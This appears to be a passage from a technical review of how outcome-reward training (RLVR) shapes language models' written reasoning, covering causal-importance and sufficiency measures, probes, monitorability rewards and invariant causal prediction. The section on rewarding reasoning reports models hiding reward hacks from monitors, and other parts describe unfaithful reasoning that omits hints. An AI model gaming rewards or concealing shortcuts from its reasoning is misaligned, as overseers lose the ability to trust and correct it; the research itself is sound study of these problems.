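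They therefore counted a response as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed ahead for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

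They also repeated the training themselves. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions almost perfectly, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

The formula explains why flawed reasoning can persist. If a model is right 99% of the time and 30% of its chains are flawed, those chains can fail at most one time in 30, even if they account for every error. Their success rate is then at most 0.033 below that of sound chains, so the reward does little to make them less frequent.

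*FAPO* (2025) similarly found that, across several models, 20% to 40% of responses with correct answers had flawed reasoning. These responses were most common early in training and became rarer later, but did not disappear. *FAPO* describes them as stepping stones because they let a model reach right answers before it can produce fully correct solutions. Penalising them improved performance, though the gains came more slowly at first.

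Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Correctness* that RLVR improves final answers without reliably improving the reasoning. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used language models to classify errors in solutions to school-level problems from GSM8K. It found that RLVR made the steps more consistent with each other, especially on problems the model had newly learned to answer, but warns that locally consistent steps may not form a valid solution.

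These results are compatible with Wen and colleagues' data. In their training run, RLVR made sound reasoning more common but still left a good deal of flawed reasoning. All the measurements assess only the quality of the text, so the justifying policy would pass.

### When training selects the wrong chain

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, examine the same question one step at a time. In their model, a chain is a sequence of choices among skills the network already has. Their task-advantage ratio is the probability of success if the model chooses a given skill at a given step, divided by the probability of success if it does not. Training makes the choice more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1.

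If the right choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates training needs to find the right sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. The right choice has this advantage when, for example, each mistake halves the chance of a correct answer. The ratio for the right choice is then at least 2, however long the chain is.

The advantage can also be tiny. Suppose each question is a string of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the entries at certain hidden positions. The model decides, one entry at a time, whether to include it in the product. Any wrong set of positions gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision helps only if all the others are correct too. If the string has 20 entries and the model starts by deciding at random, a correct decision makes the right answer only about 1.000002 times as likely as a wrong decision does. Barzilai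 and colleagues think most reasoning problems are easier than this, because partly correct reasoning usually improves the odds of a right answer.

Another of their examples shows that training can settle on a policy that earns less than the best one. A model chooses between A and B twice. Choosing A both times always earns the reward, choosing B both times earns it on half the questions, and mixed choices never do. Let p be the probability of A at each choice. After a first A, the model succeeds with probability p, and after a first B, with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal at p = 1/3, so a model that starts at 0.4 learns to choose A and gets everything right, while one that starts at 0.3 learns to choose B and gets stuck at 50%. The reward depends on both choices, so we should think of them as a two-part answer rather than as hidden reasoning.

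Barzilai and colleagues calculated this outcome for unlimited samples. With finite samples, a model may also never produce the right chain. If it writes that chain 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 responses will not contain it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can converge on a wrong type of response before the rare correct one appears.

The choice of training questions can determine whether an outcome-only reward identifies the reasoning process a model uses. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two separate chains of linked points. Given all the links and a starting point, the model has to name the last point in the starting point's chain. It may write other points first, but the reward depends only on its final answer.

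A model could solve the task by following the links forward. It could also wander, mostly backwards and occasionally forwards, and earn almost the same reward, because it would eventually reach the right end as long as it almost never jumped to the other chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues state that high reward does not identify a unique algorithm in this task.

They prove that training a network with a single simplified layer nevertheless selects the direct route if two conditions hold. The starting model must already prefer forward steps to backward ones and sometimes switch chains. More importantly, enough of the training questions must start near the end of a chain. The proof suggests that the direct route wins because a model that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to make a long jump, which can land it on either chain and make the final answer as likely to be wrong as right. If every question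 starts far from the end, training leaves the model almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chains.

Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, followed the same pattern. The model had to solve a system of equations for one variable. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and training only on difficulties 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. On a simpler version of the task, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the dependencies backwards and then calculating forwards. This is good evidence of selection, but again it concerns the written method.

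### Learning a good policy from outcomes

A separate line of theory concerns how much data a learner needs. Jia and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, outcome supervision does not need vastly more data than process supervision, even though it provides only a single number for a long series of steps.

In their setting, a trajectory has H steps, each with its own reward. Process data record every step's reward, while outcome data record only the total. The learner fits a function that assigns rewards to steps so that the sums match the recorded totals, and then uses that function to choose a policy. With n trajectories and M candidate reward functions, the error in estimating a policy's total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

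$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes any particular action in any particular situation than the policy that collected the data. If C and M stay the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many trajectories. The number of trajectories grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas earlier analyses could give exponential growth.

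The improvement is smaller for language models that treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a step. Jia and colleagues point out that each situation then includes all the text so far, so covering every situation amounts to covering every complete response.

The theorem concerns finding a policy with a high total reward and does not guarantee that the reward for each step can be recovered. As in the a + b problem, a learned function could overestimate the reward for every first step by 0.4, underestimate it for every second step by 0.4, and still get all the totals right.

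Jia and colleagues also assume that both kinds of supervision measure the same goal, so the total reward would include any step rewards for sound reasoning. In RLVR, the verifier checks only the answer, so the goal does not include the soundness of the steps, and more data cannot add it.

Jia and colleagues also show that maximising process rewards derived from outcomes leads to the same optimal policies as maximising the original outcome reward. To calculate these process rewards, a developer can stop a response partway, have a fixed policy μ finish it many times, and reward each step by how much it changed the chance of success. Over a whole response, the rewards add up on average to the policy's pass rate minus that of μ. The computing and justifying policies would therefore still earn the same average total, although the more frequent feedback might speed up learning.

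Seeing correct reasoning during training is another matter. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, consider a learner that receives questions with both the right answer and the reasoning of the function it is trying to learn. For two candidate functions, they define

$$I(h_1,h_2) = -\log P(\text{same answer and same reasoning on a random question}).$$

Suppose two candidates give different answers to 1% of questions and write different reasoning for 50% of questions, including all those where their answers differ. A learner given only the answers needs about 300 examples for a 95% chance of telling the candidates apart, while one also given the reasoning needs five.

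Altabaa and colleagues define the CoT information of a set of candidates by comparing the true function with every candidate whose answers are wrong more than a chosen fraction of the time, and taking the smallest value. For a finite set, the number of examples needed is at most the sum of the logarithm of the number of candidates and a term for the desired confidence, divided by the CoT information. Reasoning that is unrelated to the answers gives no advantage, while one example is enough if the reasoning spells out the whole function. Reasoning can mislead the learner if no candidate can reproduce it, even when some candidates get every answer right.

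The measure for a whole set leaves out candidates that give the right answers, so it still concerns how quickly one can learn to answer correctly. The measure for a pair can also show whether transcripts distinguish two policies. The computing and ignoring policies never write the same text, so their CoT information is infinite and one transcript distinguishes them. It is zero for the computing and justifying policies because their transcripts are always the same.

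### Tasks that a single pass cannot solve

Some tasks rule out the justifying and ignoring policies. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a question in a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many can happen one after another. Writing tokens raises that limit, because the network can use each new token in its next pass.

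Suppose five cups stand in a row and a long list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction acts on the result of the previous one, so the natural method is to keep track of the cups one instruction at a time. Complexity theory studies whether there is a way around this. It uses two classes of problems:

- TC⁰ contains problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, if the circuits are of reasonable size and use gates that can count any number of inputs.
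- NC¹ contains problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve, if the number of layers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Earlier work showed that a transformer of fixed depth, answering in one pass with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if it were in TC⁰, all of NC¹ would be too. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that the task with two chains of points is at least as hard. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, for any fixed number of layers there are versions of the task on which a model that answers immediately, or after writing only a fixed number of steps, must fall short of full reward by a definite amount.

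This excludes a policy that settles on its answer while reading the question. It also excludes one that writes standard filler, because we could paste the filler in after the question without changing anything, and the model would again be answering in a single pass. On such tasks, a model that earns full reward at every length must be using its text for part of the computation.

The argument depends on how we model the network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results are sensitive to choices such as the type of attention, the numerical precision and whether the model may write intermediate tokens. The argument also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

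AI systems produced results on nearby questions in late 2026, but not on this one. In October, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, but outside experts were still examining the proof (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the classes VP and VNP differ (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That result is about algebraic circuits, which add and multiply, and does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹. *Efficient adversaries* (2026), also published in November, still lists proving limits on circuits for specific true-or-false functions as a central open problem.

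Even if the classes differ, the theorem does not establish the input length at which a particular model will need written working. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so the argument does not show that 17 × 24 requires any. A large model may have enough layers to solve many ordinary questions in one pass. Developers can test this by training it to answer directly.

Even if a model needs to write text to solve a task, the outcome reward does not determine what that text means. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements. A model that tracks them one instruction at a time could write each arrangement in the usual way or use 120 arbitrary code words, one for each. Any such code would earn the same reward if the model used it consistently. The model could also combine neighbouring instructions before applying them to the cups. A KL penalty would favour ordinary descriptions if the starting model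 already used them, but the outcome reward would not.

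## Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

When a model could do a task without writing anything, experimenters can test whether its written reasoning affects the answer by changing the reasoning and asking for the answer again. Several teams have done this since 2025. Some found that RLVR makes answers depend more on the written reasoning, while others found that it often makes them depend less.

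The teams were not all measuring the same thing. At least four properties of written reasoning are easy to confuse:

- It is causally important if cutting or altering the text would change the answer.
- It is sufficient if a reader could recover the answer from the text alone.
- It is faithful if it truthfully reports what led the model to its answer.
- It is logically correct if every step is valid and the steps support the conclusion.

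Working for 17 × 24 that gives 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58 is incorrect, but it is sufficient because a reader can add the two and get 408. It may also be causally important. If a question comes with a hint that the answer is 398, a model might follow the hint, write false working that ends in 398, and copy that total as its answer. This text is causally important, because the model would have copied a different total if the working had ended in one, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the hint. The justifying policy from the multiplication example writes correct and sufficient working for 17 × 24, but the working has no effect on its answer.

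### Measuring importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues built one measure for causal importance and another for sufficiency. For the first, they take the answer a model gave after its full text of T tokens. They then cut the text after k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability p_k that it gives the same answer. With the full text this probability is p_T. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

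$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution covers two outcomes, the same answer or a different one. With base-2 logarithms, JS is 0 if the cut leaves the answer's probability unchanged, about 0.31 if the probability falls from 1 to 0.5, and 1 if it falls from 1 to 0.

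For the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the text z, which leaves z′. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, then works out an answer ŷ from z′, once with the question x in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y(x, z') = \hat y(z'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If we delete 408 from correct working for 17 × 24, the text still contains 340 and 68, and a reader can add them to get the answer without knowing the question. The reader can't get the answer from a line such as "Let me work through this carefully". Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a text can pass while leaving out necessary steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one. The choice of reader hardly matters, since scores from GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.97 with the original scores.

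If the computing policy cannot finish a multiplication without writing out the steps, it scores high on both measures. The justifying policy scores high only on SR, and the ignoring policy scores low on both.

### CIR and SR before and after RLVR

Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. They mostly chose tasks that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could already do some of the time. This model could follow instructions but had not been through RLVR. They trained it on 20,000 examples of each task, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before the answer.

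CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The most extreme example came from another model, Llama 3.2-3B, on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

To test whether these tasks needed written reasoning, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with instructions to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately did about 5 percentage points better on average. The models that reasoned first did 18 points better on tasks where either measure had ended high. So on the first group of tasks, a model could earn just as much reward without using its written reasoning, and the outcome reward created no incentive to use it.

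That explanation is incomplete, though. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, including rotating matrices, counting bits and small sudokus. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote worked solutions as if for a student. Before RLVR began, Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning in some of these solutions, but not the final answers.

| Worked solutions imitated | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
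|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy rose too, from about 0.3 with no worked solutions to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. On these eight tasks, reasoning in the text earned more reward than ignoring it, but training from the original model did not produce this behaviour. This fits the result that the starting model shapes the reasoning under a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues also found that tasks with a high SR before RLVR tended to have a high SR afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62, which fits the same result.

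The improved reasoning was not always correct. In the example that Yu and colleagues give, the model reverses the rows of a matrix, crops it to two columns, and gets 5 and 8 for the first row, but in the next line it gives that row as 5 and 5.

RLVR alone reliably raised both measures on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That threshold is not sharp, because both measures also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56. On those problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Most tasks with smaller gains became harder for the reader to verify.

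### Needing the text and following it

A low CIR shows that the model would usually have given the same answer with less text, but not that it ignores the text when it is there. Suppose a model can multiply 17 × 24 internally, but copies the total from its text whenever the text contains one. Its CIR is 0, because when the text is cut, the model does the multiplication internally and gives the same answer. But if someone changes the total in the text to 398, the model answers 398.

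CIR also depends on where in the text the answer becomes certain. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of working and would answer wrongly if stopped before the 80th token, but correctly from then on. CIR is about 0.8. If the model then checks its result for another 900 tokens, CIR falls to about 0.08, although the answer depends on the working just as much. If 900 tokens of filler came before the working instead, CIR would rise to about 0.98.

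A CIR of 0.05 could therefore come from a model that settled on its answer at the start or from one that worked it out quickly and then checked it at length. Yu and colleagues' direct-answer training helps interpret such low scores, because it shows that on many of the low-scoring tasks a model could learn to answer without any written reasoning.

### When models settle on an answer

The same method can track an answer as it develops. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed in an average of only 32% of cases across several kinds of task. Temporary changes were common, so the exact figure depends on how one counts them.

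After its answer last changed, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Datta and colleagues found that stopping early could save about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by 2%. Most of the later text therefore made no difference to the answer, but a little of it corrected a wrong one. A check that confirms the answer looks redundant on this measure, even if it would have caught a mistake had there been one.

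The model's choice of external tool almost never changed, while its answers to multiple-choice questions stayed the same throughout in about half of cases.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) also studied decisions about tools in *Therefore I am. I Think*, but they looked inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict whether a model would call a tool. In some cases the probe predicted this correctly before the model had written any reasoning.

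A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction that encoded the decision. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When it did, the written reasoning often supported the new decision. This looks a lot like the justifying policy, with one internal state influencing both the decision and the reasoning for it. The low end of the range is much weaker evidence, since over 90% of decisions there did not change.

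Results can be very different on harder questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished responses. They used a probe, forced the models to answer early, and had a monitor, another language model, look for an answer in the text so far.

On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps generating text that doesn't reveal this. They measure it as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise.

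| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this reasoning, since any explanation that gives its steps before its conclusion will delay a monitor's prediction of the answer. Still, the near-zero figure for DeepSeek-R1 on the harder questions suggests that the model was working out those answers as it wrote. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed large shifts in confidence, so those passages probably reflect real uncertainty.

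David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe ranked a successful response above an unsuccessful one 84% of the time. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, so the probe could beat chance by detecting difficulty alone. Within the easy and hard groups, the figure fell to 77% and 72% respectively, so the probe evidently picked up more than the division into easy and hard. But we can often predict that a student will solve a problem before the student has started on it, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model had already chosen an answer.

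These findings are all about finished models, so they don't establish that outcome rewards made the models commit to answers early. Pretraining could also cause early commitment by giving a model knowledge it can recall. Boppana and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason the probe could predict answers earlier for larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family.

### Studies in which RLVR strengthened the link

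The best evidence for a stronger link between the written reasoning and the answer comes from Fu and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-R1 in an addition experiment and extended it to ten models and up to six tasks per model. They call a result ideal if replacing the worked steps with random ones significantly changes accuracy but adding a misleading remark to the question does not.

Among five ordinary language models, 30% of results were ideal, compared with 63% among five reasoning models. The training method seemed to matter more than writing long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which both went through RLVR, reached 83%. Three models that had only learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text reached 50%, no better than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model. Fu and colleagues ran RLVR themselves and found that the link from text to answer became stronger during training.

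Their classification uses statistical significance rather than effect size, which produces some odd results. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, random steps lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy only from 0.807 to 0.740, and this counts as ideal. On addition, random steps lowered accuracy far more, but the result doesn't count as ideal because the misleading remark also had a significant effect, of 1.8%. The percentages show how often the text had a detectable effect, but much less about how large the effect was.

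Fu and colleagues replaced text, while Yu and colleagues cut it, which could explain part of the disagreement. Random steps can mislead a model that would have done well with no steps. A model that follows its text without needing it would therefore appear causally dependent on the text in Fu and colleagues' test but independent of it in Yu and colleagues' test.

Fu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, so the starting model is unlikely to be the main reason their results differ. The tasks probably explain more of the difference. Fu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, and when Yu and colleagues did the same, they also found a stronger link between the written reasoning and the answer. The link weakened on other kinds of puzzle, many of which a model could learn to answer immediately. An outcome reward can affect the text only through the answers,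 so we should expect RLVR to strengthen the link where written working improves accuracy and the model learns to produce it during training.

*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) studies models that look at a picture, write about its quality and then give it a score. The experiments kept the picture fixed and swapped in the text for another picture, removed the text's content, or exchanged texts between the original and trained models. RLVR made the text more useful for predicting the score, but the trained models depended on it less. Part of the improvement came from a better mapping of the picture and text to a score. This is plausible here because the picture stays in view throughout and the model can judge it directly.

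Model size has no consistent effect in these studies. In the picture experiments, the models with 7 billion parameters depended on their text less than the one with 32 billion. Yu and colleagues also found low CIR and SR on most tasks for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. However, the probe could predict answers earlier for the larger DeepSeek-R1 models. A larger model can probably do more without writing, but it can also write more useful reasoning.

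Faithfulness is a separate question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint said so. Outcome training at first made models disclose hints more often, but the improvement then levelled off, possibly because mentioning a hint doesn't make an answer more accurate. A model might learn to rely more on its written reasoning because this helps it find answers, and disclose more hints as a side effect. Once the reasoning was good enough for that purpose, the reward would not encourage further disclosure.

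### Rewarding the reasoning itself

A process reward depends directly on the written reasoning, unlike an outcome-only reward. However, a model can often satisfy a process reward by changing only the text, without changing how it reaches its answer.

Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small earlier run that was not part of any production model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words associated with reward hacking, which means earning the reward through an unintended shortcut, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

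If the 26% is the increase in the number of hacks, then there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On this rough calculation, the 61% drop in suspicious phrases is much larger than the fall in openly discussed hacks. A developer who counted only those phrases would have thought hacking was becoming rarer when it was increasing.

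Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the drop. Other models may react differently. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and a model with less control might be less able to hide a shortcut.

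The result also makes sense causally, because a reward that disfavours certain words makes those words less likely, but it reduces the behaviour they describe only if that behaviour depends on writing them. A model that can take a shortcut without discussing it can just stop discussing it. A process reward is therefore most likely to change how a model gets its answers when the written reasoning already affects those answers.

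For this reason it may be better to reward causal importance directly. Yu and colleagues tried adding CIR to the outcome reward, and in separate runs SR:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR}.$$

The CIR reward can separate the computing and justifying policies, which a grader of the text can't. The two policies respond differently when the text is cut, and CIR turns that difference into reward. CIR was estimated from ten cuts per response to save computation.

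Training on either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with plain RLVR. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend these rewards as an alternative to expert solutions. The rewards didn't improve accuracy much on tasks the starting model could hardly do, since they provide no information about how to solve a task.

A model could most easily game SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the reader sees the question both times. Yu and colleagues tested for this by removing paraphrases of the question from the reasoning, and SR still improved.

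CIR has weaknesses too. It rises when the answer becomes certain late in the text, so a model could raise it by putting filler before its working. A withholding policy could also work out 408 internally but give a wrong answer unless its text ends with "I have finished." Cutting the text off at any point would change the answer, so CIR would be close to 1 even though the text plays no part in the multiplication. SR could be used to detect this policy if that phrase were its whole text, but if the policy wrote out correct working first, it would score high on both measures. An experimenter could still detect it by changing the total in the working and leaving the final phrase alone.

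Yu and colleagues' models showed no sign of doing anything like this. Another language model judged that the rewarded responses contained more concrete steps and calculations than before, as one would hope, though their vocabulary was less varied than after training on expert solutions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, longer reasoning tended to have a higher CIR (correlation 0.7). Real working and padding would both produce that pattern, so length would be worth monitoring in a longer run.

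Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it requires neither correct answers nor a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. In models without these problems, the reasoning also became more relevant to the final answer.

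Mutual information is symmetric, however. It can be just as high when a hidden decision produces both the text and the answer as when the text produces the answer. The reward could therefore be a good way to make reasoning informative to a reader, but by itself it does not favour the computing policy over the justifying one. The reasoning did become more relevant to the answer in experiments, which is encouraging, but the definition of the reward doesn't guarantee this.

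Developers can also influence the reasoning without scoring it, by including correct examples during RLVR. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* after an outcome reward had failed badly. Their questions asked for the price of a dish, which a model had to work out from a chain of 5 to 14 statements comparing prices. Half of the questions lacked a necessary statement, so the right answer was "Unknown."

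Before training, the three small models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable questions. When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so those questions provided no training signal. Answering "Unknown" earned the reward on the other half of the questions, which were unanswerable. After GRPO, all three models scored 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones, the same scores they would get by always answering "Unknown."

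Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds correct reasoning to every group as if the model had written it, so each group has at least one success to compare the others with. The best of the three models reached 99.3% accuracy on both kinds of question. The other two improved less, to 65.7% and 60.6% overall. Imitating correct solutions first and then running GRPO, which resembles what worked for Yu and colleagues, gave only 51% to 61%.

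The prices lay between 10 and 50, so guessing can't account for the best model's 99.3% accuracy. But that accuracy doesn't show that the model gets its answers from the steps it writes. One could test this by changing a price halfway through the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. ANCHOR requires a correct derivation for every training question, which is easy to generate for these puzzles and much harder for open-ended problems.

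## How variation across environments separates causes from shortcuts

Changing a model's written reasoning shows whether its answer depends on that text. Experimenters can also change the question after training, for instance by adding a misleading remark to a sum, to see which features of the question the answer depends on. This dependence is the second of the four meanings of "reasoning process". Developers can vary the questions during training too, so that a model loses reward if it relies on the wrong feature.

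Suppose the training questions are statements such as "17 × 24 = 408", and the model must answer "true" or "false". Three variables matter:

- C, the intended feature, is whether the statement is in fact true.
- T is the answer in the answer key, which the verifier uses. The person who compiled the key made random mistakes on 10% of the statements.
- S, the shortcut, is a tick or a cross beside the statement. Someone copied it from the key, also with random mistakes 10% of the time.

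A model that does the arithmetic and a model that only reads the mark each match the key on 90% of the questions. They give different answers to 18% of the questions, but each matches the key on half of those, so they earn the same average reward.

### Screening off

One feature screens off another if, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the answer that earns the reward. In symbols, S screens off C if

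$$p(t \mid s, c) = p(t \mid s).$$

In the example, neither feature screens off the other. In the key, 90% of the ticked statements are labeled "true". The figure is 98.8% for ticked statements that are true and 50% for those that are false, so C still adds information.

If the marks copied the key perfectly, S would screen off C, meaning that C would not help predict success once S was known. A model that read the marks would earn full reward while a model that did the arithmetic would earn 90%, so the reward would favour the shortcut.

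If neither the key nor the marks contained mistakes, C and S would always agree, and each would screen off the other. Both models would give the same answer to every question, so asking more such questions could not show which feature a model was using.

A second environment can separate doing the arithmetic from reading the mark. Suppose another batch of questions has the same kind of key, but someone chose the ticks and crosses by tossing a coin. The arithmetic still agrees with the key 90% of the time, while the mark agrees 50%. On an equal mixture of the two batches, arithmetic is rewarded 90% of the time and reading the mark 70%, so an ordinary outcome reward favours arithmetic.

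That worked because the shortcut failed often enough in one batch. If it had been right 95% of the time in one batch and 92% in the other, the reward would still have favoured it. But its reliability would have varied between batches while the arithmetic's stayed the same, which is evidence about which feature is the cause.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. If we know all the direct causes of a variable, its distribution given those causes should stay the same when something else in the system changes. Printing the marks differently does not alter how the key depends on the arithmetic. The method has four steps:

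1. List the candidate features and form every possible set of them, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the distribution of T given those features is the same in every environment.
3. Reject the sets that fail.
4. Report the features that belong to every remaining set.

The example has four sets. When only the marks change between environments, the test rejects {S} because the mark's reliability falls from 90% to 50%. It also rejects {C, S} because the share of true statements with a tick that are keyed "true" falls from 98.8% to 90%. It accepts {C}, but it also accepts the empty set because half of the statements are keyed "true" in both environments. No feature belongs to both accepted sets, so the method returns no features.

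Changing the marks shows only that they are not a cause of the key. The same data could have arisen if C were an effect of T rather than its cause. We know that the key does not determine whether 17 × 24 is 408, but the method does not assume this.

Changing C resolves the problem. If 80% of the statements in the second environment are true, the key labels 74% of them "true" instead of 50%, so the test rejects the empty set and only {C} remains. The table shows this case and several others, assuming unlimited data. In the first environment, half the statements are true, and the key and the marks each have a 10% error rate.

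| Change in the second environment | Accepted sets | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | None |
| Marks become random | Empty set, {C} | None |
| Marks become random; 80% of statements true | {C} | C |
| 80% of statements true; marks as before | {C}, {C, S} | C |
| Key has 30% errors | Empty set, {S} | None |
| Marks become random; 80% true; key has 30% errors | None | None |

The first row also covers training in a single environment. With no variation across environments, every set passes, so the method never identifies a cause.

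In the fourth row, the shortcut's reliability never varies. The method still returns C, because it returns only what the accepted sets have in common. But {C, S} also passes, and it predicts the key better than C alone. A learner that selected the most accurate stable predictor would therefore use the shortcut.

In the last two rows, someone intervenes on the answer by making the key less accurate. This changes the relation between the arithmetic and the key, so the test rejects the true cause. The fifth row is more worrying because the marks still copy the key with 10% errors. The mark is now the stable feature, and a learner looking for stability would choose it over the arithmetic. If such interventions are rare and affect at most V environments, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting any set of features that is stable in all but V environments.

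We can restate all of this as d-separation by adding a variable E for the environment. In the third row the arrows are C → T → S, with further arrows from E to C and from E to S. A set of features passes if it d-separates T from E:

- Conditioning on C blocks E → C → T. The other path, E → S ← T, has a collider at S and is already blocked, so {C} passes.
- Adding S to the set opens that collider, so {C, S} fails.
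- Without C, the path E → C → T stays open, so the empty set and {S} fail.

If the marks do not vary across environments, there is no arrow from E to S, and {C, S} also passes. If someone changes how the key depends on the statements, there is an arrow directly from E to T, and no set of features can block it.

### What the method guarantees

With finite data, the tests sometimes make mistakes. Let A* be the true set of direct causes and  the set the method reports. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then

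$$P(\hat A \subseteq A^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof relies on A* being one of the sets the method tests. If A* passes, it contains every reported feature, because the method reports only features that belong to all the sets that pass. The test wrongly rejects A* with probability at most α. No correction for the number of sets is needed, because the proof depends only on the test of A*.

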